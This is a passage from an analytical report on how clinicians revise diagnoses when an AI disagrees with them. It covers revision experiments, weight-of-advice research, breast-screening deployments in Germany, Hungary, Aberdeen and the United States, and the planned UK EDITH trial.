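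| Endoscopy, small bowel | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| Spinal X-rays | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% |

In every study, the beneficial rate was higher than the harmful rate, and the final answers were more accurate than the first ones. But the amount of revision varied widely. The knee radiologists rejected most of the AI's advice, whether it was correct or not. The colorectal endoscopists accepted about three-quarters of the AI's correct advice, but they also abandoned more than a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

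The X-ray result is the least certain because it comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Seven people judging 12 images once would produce 84 judgments, but the published counts add up to 288. The MRI and ECG counts are also higher than the number of readers times the number of cases. Repeated judgments by the same people on the same cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

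### When the final answers beat both parties

Campagner and colleagues assume that people keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They then prove a simple condition for the final answers to be more accurate than both the people's first answers and the AI's.

Under this assumption, the final answers can differ from the AI's only when the person rejects its advice. Each rejection of wrong advice adds one correct answer relative to the AI's total, and each rejection of correct advice subtracts one. The final answers are therefore more accurate than the AI's exactly when people reject wrong advice in more cases than they reject correct advice. Similarly, the final answers are more accurate than the first answers exactly when beneficial revisions outnumber harmful ones.

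In other words, when people side with themselves they must be right more than half the time, and when they side with the AI it must be right more than half the time. This depends on the number of cases, so rejecting wrong advice at a higher rate than correct advice is not enough. The knee radiologists rejected 91% of wrong advice and 84% of correct advice, but when they disagreed with the AI, it was right more often than wrong. As a result, they rejected correct advice 238 times and wrong advice only 202 times, which made their final answers less accurate than the AI's.

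Beneficial revisions outnumbered harmful ones in all seven studies. Rejections of wrong advice outnumbered rejections of correct advice in only three studies, those on ulcerative colitis, colorectal endoscopy and spinal X-rays. The final answers were more accurate than both the initial human answers and the AI's answers in the same three studies.

People sometimes change an answer even when the AI agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues therefore prove a more general version, in which both margins must exceed the number of shared right answers abandoned minus the number of shared errors corrected. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists abandoned 16 shared right answers and corrected ten shared errors, a net loss of six, which was well below their margins of 36 and 33.

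### The "dominance trap"

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians' first answers in all four studies where their final answers failed to beat both the AI and those first answers. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI may discourage people from correcting its errors. They recommend that designers slow users down and keep them actively involved.

The counts fit poorly with the explanation that people had become too deferential. Deferential people would have given up many right answers when the AI was wrong, but in the four failures they kept about 85% to 91% of them, compared with 78% in the successful ulcerative colitis study and 64% in the successful colorectal study. They also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, which was the bigger problem.

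If the clinicians had avoided every harmful revision, their final answers would have been more accurate than the AI's in only one of the four studies, the small-bowel study, where they were already within half a percentage point of the AI's accuracy. In the other three, they could have beaten the AI only by accepting more of its correct advice.

A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI is harder to outperform. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in 1,025 disagreements and the clinicians in 485. The clinicians correctly rejected its advice 410 times. To outperform the AI, they would also have needed to accept more than 60% of its correct advice, even if they had kept every answer they shared with it, but they accepted 37%. Deference may still be a problem for people who see the AI's answer first or have used the system for years, but slowing people down would probably not have helped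 in these studies if it made them reject more advice.

### Why people keep their own answers

Psychologists have studied this reluctance for decades, mostly with advice from other people. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

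If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 26%, the pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

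Moving 37% of the way toward an adviser's estimate loses little accuracy if the adviser is no better than the person. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each measure tumours with an error of 4 mm, and their errors are unrelated. Weighting the two measurements equally would reduce the error to 2.83 mm, and moving 37% of the way reduces it to 2.92 mm. But if the radiologist's error is 8 mm, moving 37% of the way leaves an error of 5.25 mm, compared with 4 mm for the AI's measurement alone.

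Yes-or-no decisions can hide a partial move toward the AI's answer. In the earlier example of a radiologist at 30% and an AI at 80%, the equal average was above the 50% cut-off. But a radiologist who moves only 37% of the way toward the AI reaches 48.5% and keeps the original answer. Some of the rejections in the clinical studies may therefore come from people who gave the AI some weight, but too little to change their answer.

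*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people discount advice. They may start from their first estimate and adjust too little, or they may favour their own view because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in the first decision combined with low trust in the advice.

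If recording an answer were the main cause, programmes could avoid the problem by not asking for one. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) tested this with students who estimated the calories in various foods. In the first experiment, one group recorded an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. They kept their own number 52.5% of the time, and their final estimates were off by an average of 76.2 calories. A second group saw six estimates without being told which food they were for, so they could not form an opinion of their own. Their final estimates were off by an average of only 66.0 calories.

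In the second experiment, students who knew the food saw six estimates without first recording their own. Their average error was 76.0 calories, almost the same as when students had recorded an estimate. Knowing enough to form an opinion seems to have made students underuse the advice, whether or not they recorded it. A simple average of the six estimates had an error of about 55 calories, lower than that of any group.

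Better information about the adviser may not solve the problem either. In two experiments reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and answered again. The researchers compared the final answers with those of a statistical model that made the best use of the same information. People relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight, even in the second experiment, where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. Their answers fell especially far short of the model's when they had the best advisers.

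People give an AI little weight in some experiments, but not in all of them. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% towards a human expert's, so they discounted the two about equally. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems at once, they gave their first forecast only about 35% of the weight in their final one.

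### Giving up a right answer

Other studies have found much more deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively. These figures compare accuracy on different mammograms rather than first and final answers on the same one, so they do not give a harmful revision rate.

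In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. They made 1,300 assessments of ear images and initially disagreed with the AI in 499. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and 379 of those final diagnoses were right. The reported totals imply a beneficial revision rate of at least 84% and a harmful rate of about 30%. Accepting most of the AI's advice corrected far more errors than it caused because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

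Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, but in 33 of these the AI had agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis. Some people evidently change their minds for reasons other than the AI's answer. Blaming the AI for every change from right to wrong in an experiment will therefore exaggerate its influence.

A comparison group can show how many errors would have happened anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which the AI ran in every consultation, but only some doctors saw its suggested diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who didn't see it. Most of the matching errors may therefore have happened without the suggestion, and the difference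 between the groups could be due to chance.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice, but it can also lead people to reject good advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a condition that changes the lining of the gullet. Correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one in 8.3% of cases, and non-experts benefited more often than experts. In 16% of cases, the final diagnosis was wrong even though the AI was right.

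### Harmful switches in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the percentages again, this time with an AI's estimates visible. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure.

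The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of genetic test. People switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments, moving to the correct side in 29 and to the wrong side in 38. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, these switches left more of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

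Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 assessments. The harmful revision rate must be higher, because it excludes the many assessments in which a harmful revision was impossible. But the AI may not have caused all 38 switches, because the two estimates were made two weeks apart. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% on another without any advice. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

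Agreement with the AI can also do harm. In an experiment of the same design, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*) found that people gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own wrong one. In the clinical studies, people rarely corrected errors they shared with the AI. The knee radiologists corrected one of 83, and the clinicians in the bleeding study corrected four of 367. A procedure that reopens only cases where the human and the AI disagree would not have sent any of these errors back for review.

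### Does the order matter?

If people hold on to their first answers, showing them the AI's answer earlier should increase its influence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

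The eight radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which the researchers reported as 5% of their disagreements with the AI. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start and 94% for the AI alone. Part of the gap may reflect the researchers' definition of the correct answer as the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

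Among the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who saw the AI's answers first were right slightly more often than those who committed to their own answers first when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Both differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they are in the directions that greater reliance on the AI would produce. Committing first did not lengthen the task, but it made radiologists less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A programme that relies on radiologists to refer difficult disagreements may therefore receive too few referrals.

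Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4, which newer language models have long surpassed. The physicians listed possible diagnoses, evidence and next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first. In both groups, the AI also compared its reasoning with the physician's. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. The other group scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.

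The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On just the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. When physicians answered first, their score on this part rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), so neither order gave physicians a clear advantage over it.

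When the physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system before it gave its own. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its answers seem to have moved towards the physicians'. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced what the AI could add. A programme that uses a language model as an independent reader should therefore also make the AI commit to an answer before it sees the person's judgment.

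### Display and time pressure

The way software presents an AI's answer can affect how people respond to it. In the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle appeared beside any finding with an AI confidence of at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings with a confidence between 55% and 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. Among those who committed to an answer first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The small difference in confidence is unlikely to explain such large increases, so many radiologists were probably responding to the triangle. The effect occurred even though the software also displayed the exact confidence.

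Explanations may not protect people from bad AI advice. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Showing explanations of the predictions did not prevent the loss.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the pathology professionals to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The weight of the AI's estimate in their final answers rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of harmful switches was the same with and without the time limit (19 of 280), but the average error in those cases was larger with the limit, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. With only 19 switches in each condition, this difference is uncertain. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

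None of these experiments isolated the effect of requiring people to give a reason for overriding the AI. This requirement could make people reconsider more carefully, but it could also make accepting the AI's answer easier than rejecting it, which would raise the rates of both beneficial and harmful revisions.

### Free revision or the stronger party

An institution could avoid the problems of revision by always using the answer of the human or the AI, whichever is more accurate overall. In the seven clinical studies, free revision beat this rule by 9.4 percentage points for spinal X-rays, 3.4 for colorectal endoscopy and 1.6 for ulcerative colitis. Free revision did worse than the rule by 0.5 points for the small bowel, 3.0 for knee MRI, 3.6 for ECGs and 5.6 for bleeding.

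Free revision gave more accurate answers than the AI alone where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and less accurate answers where the AI was more accurate. The physicians and veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first also scored below the AI alone. As AI systems improve, letting people overrule them freely will probably make the final answers less accurate than the AI's at more institutions.

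But the institution has to know which party is stronger. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists were right on 227 of 288 judgments and the AI on 224, a difference too small to show which was stronger. Choosing the wrong party can also reduce accuracy more than imperfect revision does. In the ECG study, the clinicians alone were 10.7 points less accurate than the AI, whereas free revision was 3.6 points less accurate. In all seven studies, free revision was more accurate than the weaker party.

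These comparisons also give missed cancers and false alarms the same weight, although people may be better at rejecting one kind of wrong advice than the other.

An institution that stores first answers, AI answers, final answers and outcomes can apply Campagner and colleagues' condition to each type of case. If people who reject the AI's advice on small masses are right more than half the time, letting them overrule it there improves accuracy. If they are usually wrong when they reject its advice on calcifications, the AI's answer should stand or a third person should decide.

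## Live deployments in screening

In a live deployment, the people who settle a disagreement decide whether a woman comes back for tests. The deployments with the most detailed records deal with cases in which radiologists clear a woman but the AI flags her. In Germany, the radiologist who cleared her reviews her mammogram again, while in Hungary and Aberdeen someone else does.

### A second look by the same radiologist

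In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either flags a woman, they discuss her case with a head radiologist at a consensus meeting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the PRAIM study, which added software called Vara MG at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, radiologists first read the mammogram without any marks. If they called it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

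| Step, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Women | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called the case normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Cases with an accepted alert went to the consensus meeting, which dismissed about half of the women and recalled the other 541. Of these recalls, 337 were false alarms, or about 1.7 for each cancer found, compared with about six across all recalls in the AI group.

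Most of the accepted alerts were wrong. By the counting method used in the revision experiments, radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one 204 times and, as far as anyone knows, a right answer to a wrong one 873 times. The revisions could still be worthwhile because the consensus meeting cancelled 536 of the 873 mistaken changes, and a needless recall does much less harm than a missed cancer.

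Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. After a rejection, the woman was recalled only if the other radiologist flagged her. The researchers could not tell whether these rejections avoided false alarms or missed cancers, and left the question to a follow-up of two to three years. In the London reader study, arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for some women, and about one in 26 of those women had cancer. At that rate, about 44 of the women whose alerts were rejected in Germany would have cancer.

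The PRAIM researchers write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is true only if the other radiologist also cleared the women, and the published counts do not show how often that happened. An earlier study of past screening exams suggests that the other radiologist could have flagged many of them. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the same combination of tags and alerts for a single radiologist, which raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. But double reading had already found every cancer in their data, so the whole gain in sensitivity came from cancers that another radiologist had caught.

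Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every alert. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted fewer than half, and a replay cannot predict this kind of behaviour.

### When radiologists choose which cases to read with AI

PRAIM also compared women screened with and without the AI, but the radiologists decided which software to use for each case. They could already see the "normal" tags in the worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. The control group therefore contained more of the difficult cases.

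The researchers had to change their analysis plan to adjust for whether the AI had tagged the case as normal and for which radiologists had read it. They gave the most weight to kinds of cases that were common in both groups. The adjustment made a large difference to the results.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Tagged as normal by the AI | 59.4% | 53.3% |
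| Cancers found per 1,000, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled 2.5% fewer women, but that difference could be due to chance. Before adjustment, they recalled 16% more women with the AI, even though more of the women screened with it had mammograms tagged as normal. The finding that the AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, which in effect attributes the extra recalls to differences between the radiologists.

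The adjustment may well be right. The researchers tested several methods on simulated data and chose the one that removed the bias. They also tested it on an imaginary intervention, which could have no effect, and it found almost none. But the adjustment and these checks all rely on the same explanation of why radiologists switched software. If radiologists also moved the most worrying of the untagged cases to their usual software, the adjustment would not correct for this, and the AI group would appear to have fewer cancers and fewer recalls than it should.

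The comparison also measures the combined effect of the alerts and the tags. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, so the tags affected how radiologists worked.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found after alerts, 30% were in situ, about the same share as among the extra cancers that second readers found in the English records. As in England, some of these may be overdiagnoses.

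### Review by another person

In the Hungarian deployment, each mammogram first went through ordinary double reading, with arbitration if the two radiologists disagreed. If the decision was not to recall the woman but the AI flagged her, an additional arbitrator reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marks visible. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* covers a pilot in 2021 and the first seven months of daily use, from July 2022, at four sites. The AI was an earlier version of Mia, the tool later used in Aberdeen.

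Across the two periods, there were 70 more recalls and 24 more cancers detected among 25,065 women. In the pilot, three senior radiologists read every flagged case, and one of them made the final decision after considering all three opinions. In daily use, one of the three read each flagged case and decided alone. By then the sites had also raised the AI's threshold, so it flagged fewer women.

The GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen used almost the same procedure. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that two or three senior readers reviewed the case of each woman whom routine screening had cleared but the AI had flagged.

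| | PRAIM alerts | Hungary, pilot | Hungary, daily use | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | The same radiologist, then a consensus meeting | Three senior radiologists | One senior radiologist | Two or three senior readers |
| Women screened | 260,739 | 9,112 | 15,953 | 10,889 |
| Cases reviewed | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Recalled | 541 | 22 | 48 | 55 |
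| Cancers found | 204 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Cases reviewed per cancer found | 11 | 79 | 108 | 122 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The German procedure's far greater apparent efficiency does not show that the original radiologist is the better reviewer. The German alerts came before the other radiologist's answer was taken into account, so easier cancers were still left to find, whereas in Hungary and Aberdeen at least two people had already cleared every woman under review. The German alert also had a much stricter threshold.

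The Hungarian researchers calculated that a stricter threshold, flagging about 3% of women, would have reduced reviews in the two periods from 2,210 to 731 and recalls from 70 to 38. The remaining reviews would still have found 21 of the 24 cancers, or one for every 35 reviews. In Aberdeen, a stricter threshold would have avoided a third of the reviews and missed only one cancer.

The number of additional cancers per 1,000 women fell by half between the Hungarian pilot and daily use. The higher threshold can explain little of this, because even at the strictest threshold the AI would have flagged 11 of the 13 cancers in the pilot. Three radiologists may notice more cancers than one, but with so few cancers the fall could be due to chance.

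### What the reviewers in Aberdeen did

The Aberdeen reviewers had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious ones. This threshold is lower than an arbitrator might otherwise apply. It may have helped them accept some of the AI's less obvious flags, though they still dismissed 96% of all its flags.

Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. One of the two original readers had presumably flagged each of them, and a third reader had decided against recall. The AI's flag gave these women another review, so this procedure can catch cancers that an arbitrator dismissed as well as those that both readers overlooked. Nobody tested whether a further review without the AI would have caught the same four.

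Longer reviews ended in recall more often. The reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and 17% of those whose reviews took one to two minutes. But a programme could not save much time by cutting the short reviews without missing cancers, because seven of the 11 cancers were found in reviews of a minute or less. Reviews took about half a minute per case and involved two or three people, so finding each additional cancer took roughly two to three hours of senior readers' time.

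Technical problems limited the benefit. A coding error ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the AI never received the images of 4,992 women. The AI also excluded 1,260 mammograms of types it could not process. The affected women received ordinary double reading, so the failure put them at no greater risk than before. But if the AI had received the missing images and performed as well on them as on the others, the reviewers would probably have found four or five more cancers.

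Neither evaluation had long enough follow-up to count cancers among the dismissed women. The Hungarian follow-up lasted only two to nine months, and the Aberdeen researchers did not yet have three years of data on interval cancers.

### A second expert who only advises

In the United States, one person normally reads each mammogram, so a review triggered by an AI flag can be the only second reading it gets. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) studied such a procedure at 109 sites in four states. Most of the researchers worked for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

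1. The radiologist reads the mammogram with the AI's marks and a four-level rating of suspicion available.
2. If the radiologist does not recall the woman and her AI score is above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviews the case.
3. If the specialist also finds it suspicious, the specialist sends feedback to the radiologist.
4. The radiologist makes the final decision.

This differs from the Hungarian procedure in two ways. The specialist cannot recall the woman, so the person who made the original decision can still refuse to recall her. The radiologist also has the AI's output from the start, so does not commit to a judgment without it. The specialist therefore receives only the disagreements that remain after the radiologist has had a chance to follow the AI.

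The specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8.0%. Louis and colleagues compared the results with 370,692 examinations from before the change.

| | Before | With AI and specialist review |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The additional recalls were more likely to find a cancer than the usual ones. There were about six more recalls and one more cancer detected per 1,000 examinations, so about one in six of the extra recalls found a cancer. The gain remained after adjusting for age, ethnicity, breast density and the radiologist who read the examination.

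The comparison cannot show how much the specialists contributed, because the sites introduced the marks and the specialist review together. If the specialists accounted for the entire gain, they found about one cancer for every 81 reviews, a rate similar to that of the Hungarian pilot. If radiologists found most of the additional cancers by following the marks on the first reading, the reviews were much less productive. Other changes between the two periods could also have affected the results, since examinations were not randomly assigned to the two procedures.

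### Why the first reader's false alarms remain

All these reviews begin only when a person has cleared a woman and the AI has flagged her. If the first reader raises a false alarm and the AI correctly clears the woman, no alert appears and no additional reviewer sees the case. The reviews can therefore add recalls but not cancel them. The labelling of older mammography software contains the same one-sided rule.

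In Hungary, double reading led to 1,867 recalls over the two periods, and no cancer was found in 1,503 of the women recalled. The additional arbitrators could not reverse any of these false alarms, and they added 46 more. In Aberdeen, the additional reviews raised the number of recalls by 11.3%.

The German alerts could only add recalls, so they can't explain why the adjusted recall rate stayed level either. If the adjustment is right, recalls must have fallen elsewhere. The researchers suggest the "normal" tags made radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. But radiologists still recalled some women whose mammograms had the tag, and only about 1% of them had cancer.

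The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every tagged woman automatically. The adjusted recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate still 16.7% higher. In the AI group's records, automatic clearance would have avoided about 94 false alarms for each cancer it missed. By the break-even rule, it would be worthwhile unless missing one of these cancers did more than about 94 times as much harm as a false alarm. It would also leave more than half of the mammograms unseen by any person.

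The Aberdeen researchers simulated a more cautious way to reduce recalls. If the first reader and the AI both clear a woman, the AI counts as the second reader. Everyone else has ordinary double reading, and senior readers still review cases that only the AI flagged. In the simulation, this still detected all 11 additional cancers and all 106 found by routine screening. Recalls fell by 0.8% instead of rising by 11.3%, and human readings fell by 19% to 31%, depending on how many people reviewed each flag.

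This simulation eliminates only the recalls that the second reader would have started. A false alarm from the first reader still goes to the second reader, and the AI's all-clear does not affect the decision. It can do so only if the disagreement between the first reader and the AI goes to someone who can cancel the recall, as happens when the AI replaces the second reader on every case.

### The EDITH trial

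The UK trial launched in November 2026, called EDITH, will test this replacement in a randomised comparison. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three procedures:

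- **Ordinary screening:** two people read each mammogram.
- **Replacement:** one person reads the mammogram, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- **Triage:** the AI reads first. One person reads the mammogram if the AI rates the chance of cancer as low, and two people read it if the rating is high. They can see the AI's result.

In all three groups, disagreements about recall go to a third reader or a panel. In the triage group, women with very high AI scores always go to arbitration. The researchers randomly assign each centre one AI tool.

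Random assignment removes the main weakness of PRAIM, because radiologists cannot choose which women are screened with the AI. Unlike the replays, the replacement group will also involve actual arbitration of disagreements between a person and an AI, with consequences for patients. The London readers had little experience with AI, but EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a period at each centre when experts can get used to the AI's results while two people still read every mammogram.

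EDITH aims to detect at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, in line with the earlier Swedish trial MASAI. Simply replacing a radiologist with an AI may not achieve this, since doing so found only about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in both the London reader study and the Stockholm trial. With about 220,000 women in each EDITH group and roughly nine cancers per 1,000, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.6 per 1,000, or slightly more because the researchers randomise whole clinic days. EDITH probably could not distinguish a gain of 0.2 from no gain, but it could rule out a large loss.

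The trial should give a clearer answer about false alarms. The researchers will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000 women, and the margin of error for recalls should be a little over one per 1,000. They will also count arbitrations, which will test the workload estimates from the replays.

The trial's ISRCTN entry lists interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen among the later outcomes. If the centres keep the AI's original flags, the researchers can count how many of the women whose flags the arbitrators dismissed turned out to have cancer. In London, arbitration removed most of the AI's potential for earlier detection. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and the final analysis requires more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

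The triage group will be less informative about disagreements, because its readers can see the AI's result before they answer. MASAI combined triage with AI marks on the screen, so its results do not isolate the effect of how radiologists handled disagreements.

EDITH has no group in which the original reader must look again, and none in which an additional person reviews the AI's flags after two people have cleared the woman. It also does not randomise whether a third reader or a panel arbitrates. The researchers could compare centres that use different methods, but those centres may also differ in their staff, patients and AI tools.

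## What a disagreement reveals about the case

Most of the procedures described so far use disagreement to choose which cases get another look. That choice relies on three separate claims:

- Cases on which the human and the AI disagree are harder than the rest.
- Someone is more likely to have made a mistake on them.
- Reviewing them is the best use of limited expert time.

The claims about difficulty and mistakes follow from simple arithmetic if the human's and the AI's errors are at least partly independent. The claim about expert time needs separate evidence.

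### Why disagreement points to hard cases

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 cases are easy and 1,000 are hard. The human and the AI are each wrong on 2% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, independently within each group. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the easy cases and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the hard ones.

| | Human and AI agree | Human and AI disagree |
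|---|---|---|
| All cases | 9,227 | 773 |
| Hard cases | 580 (6%) | 420 (54%) |
| Cases the human got wrong | 94 (1%) | 386 (50%) |

The human and the AI have the same error rates here, so the human is wrong in half of their disagreements. A less accurate AI would produce more disagreements in which the human was right.

Emergency X-rays provide some direct evidence that disagreement is more common in difficult cases, though the disagreements were between people. In *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, emergency doctors and radiologists disagreed about 172 of 1,772 patients (9.7%). They disagreed about nine of the 15 patients whose X-rays the radiologist called doubtful. The AI classified only ten of those 15 correctly.

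Agreement is falsely reassuring when the human and the AI have the same blind spot. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hard cases show a type of tumour that neither can recognise, so they agree on all 100 and are always wrong. The human's error rate among agreed cases doubles to 2%, even though the number of disagreements falls from 773 to 731.

People can share blind spots too. *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system* tested an AI on prostate biopsies from 100 patients. The AI's flags led to four diagnoses being upgraded to cancer, which three experienced pathologists had not initially diagnosed.

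### Estimating the errors that both made

Disagreements can give a rough idea of how many errors go unnoticed when the human and the AI agree. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared radiologists' reports with an AI's output on 4,946 head CT scans. The radiologists and the AI both reported bleeding on 205 scans and disagreed on 162. A neuroradiologist reviewed only the disagreements and confirmed 62 bleeds, of which the radiologists had missed 29 and the AI 33.

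The study estimates that radiologists missed 10.9% of all bleeds and the AI 12.4%. Both figures leave out any bleeds that neither of them reported. If their misses were independent, the number missed by both would be about

29 × 33 / 205 = 4.7.

Ecologists use this method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the radiologists and the AI tended to miss the same faint bleeds, the true number would be higher than five, and the disagreements alone could not show by how much.

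### Audits of issued reports

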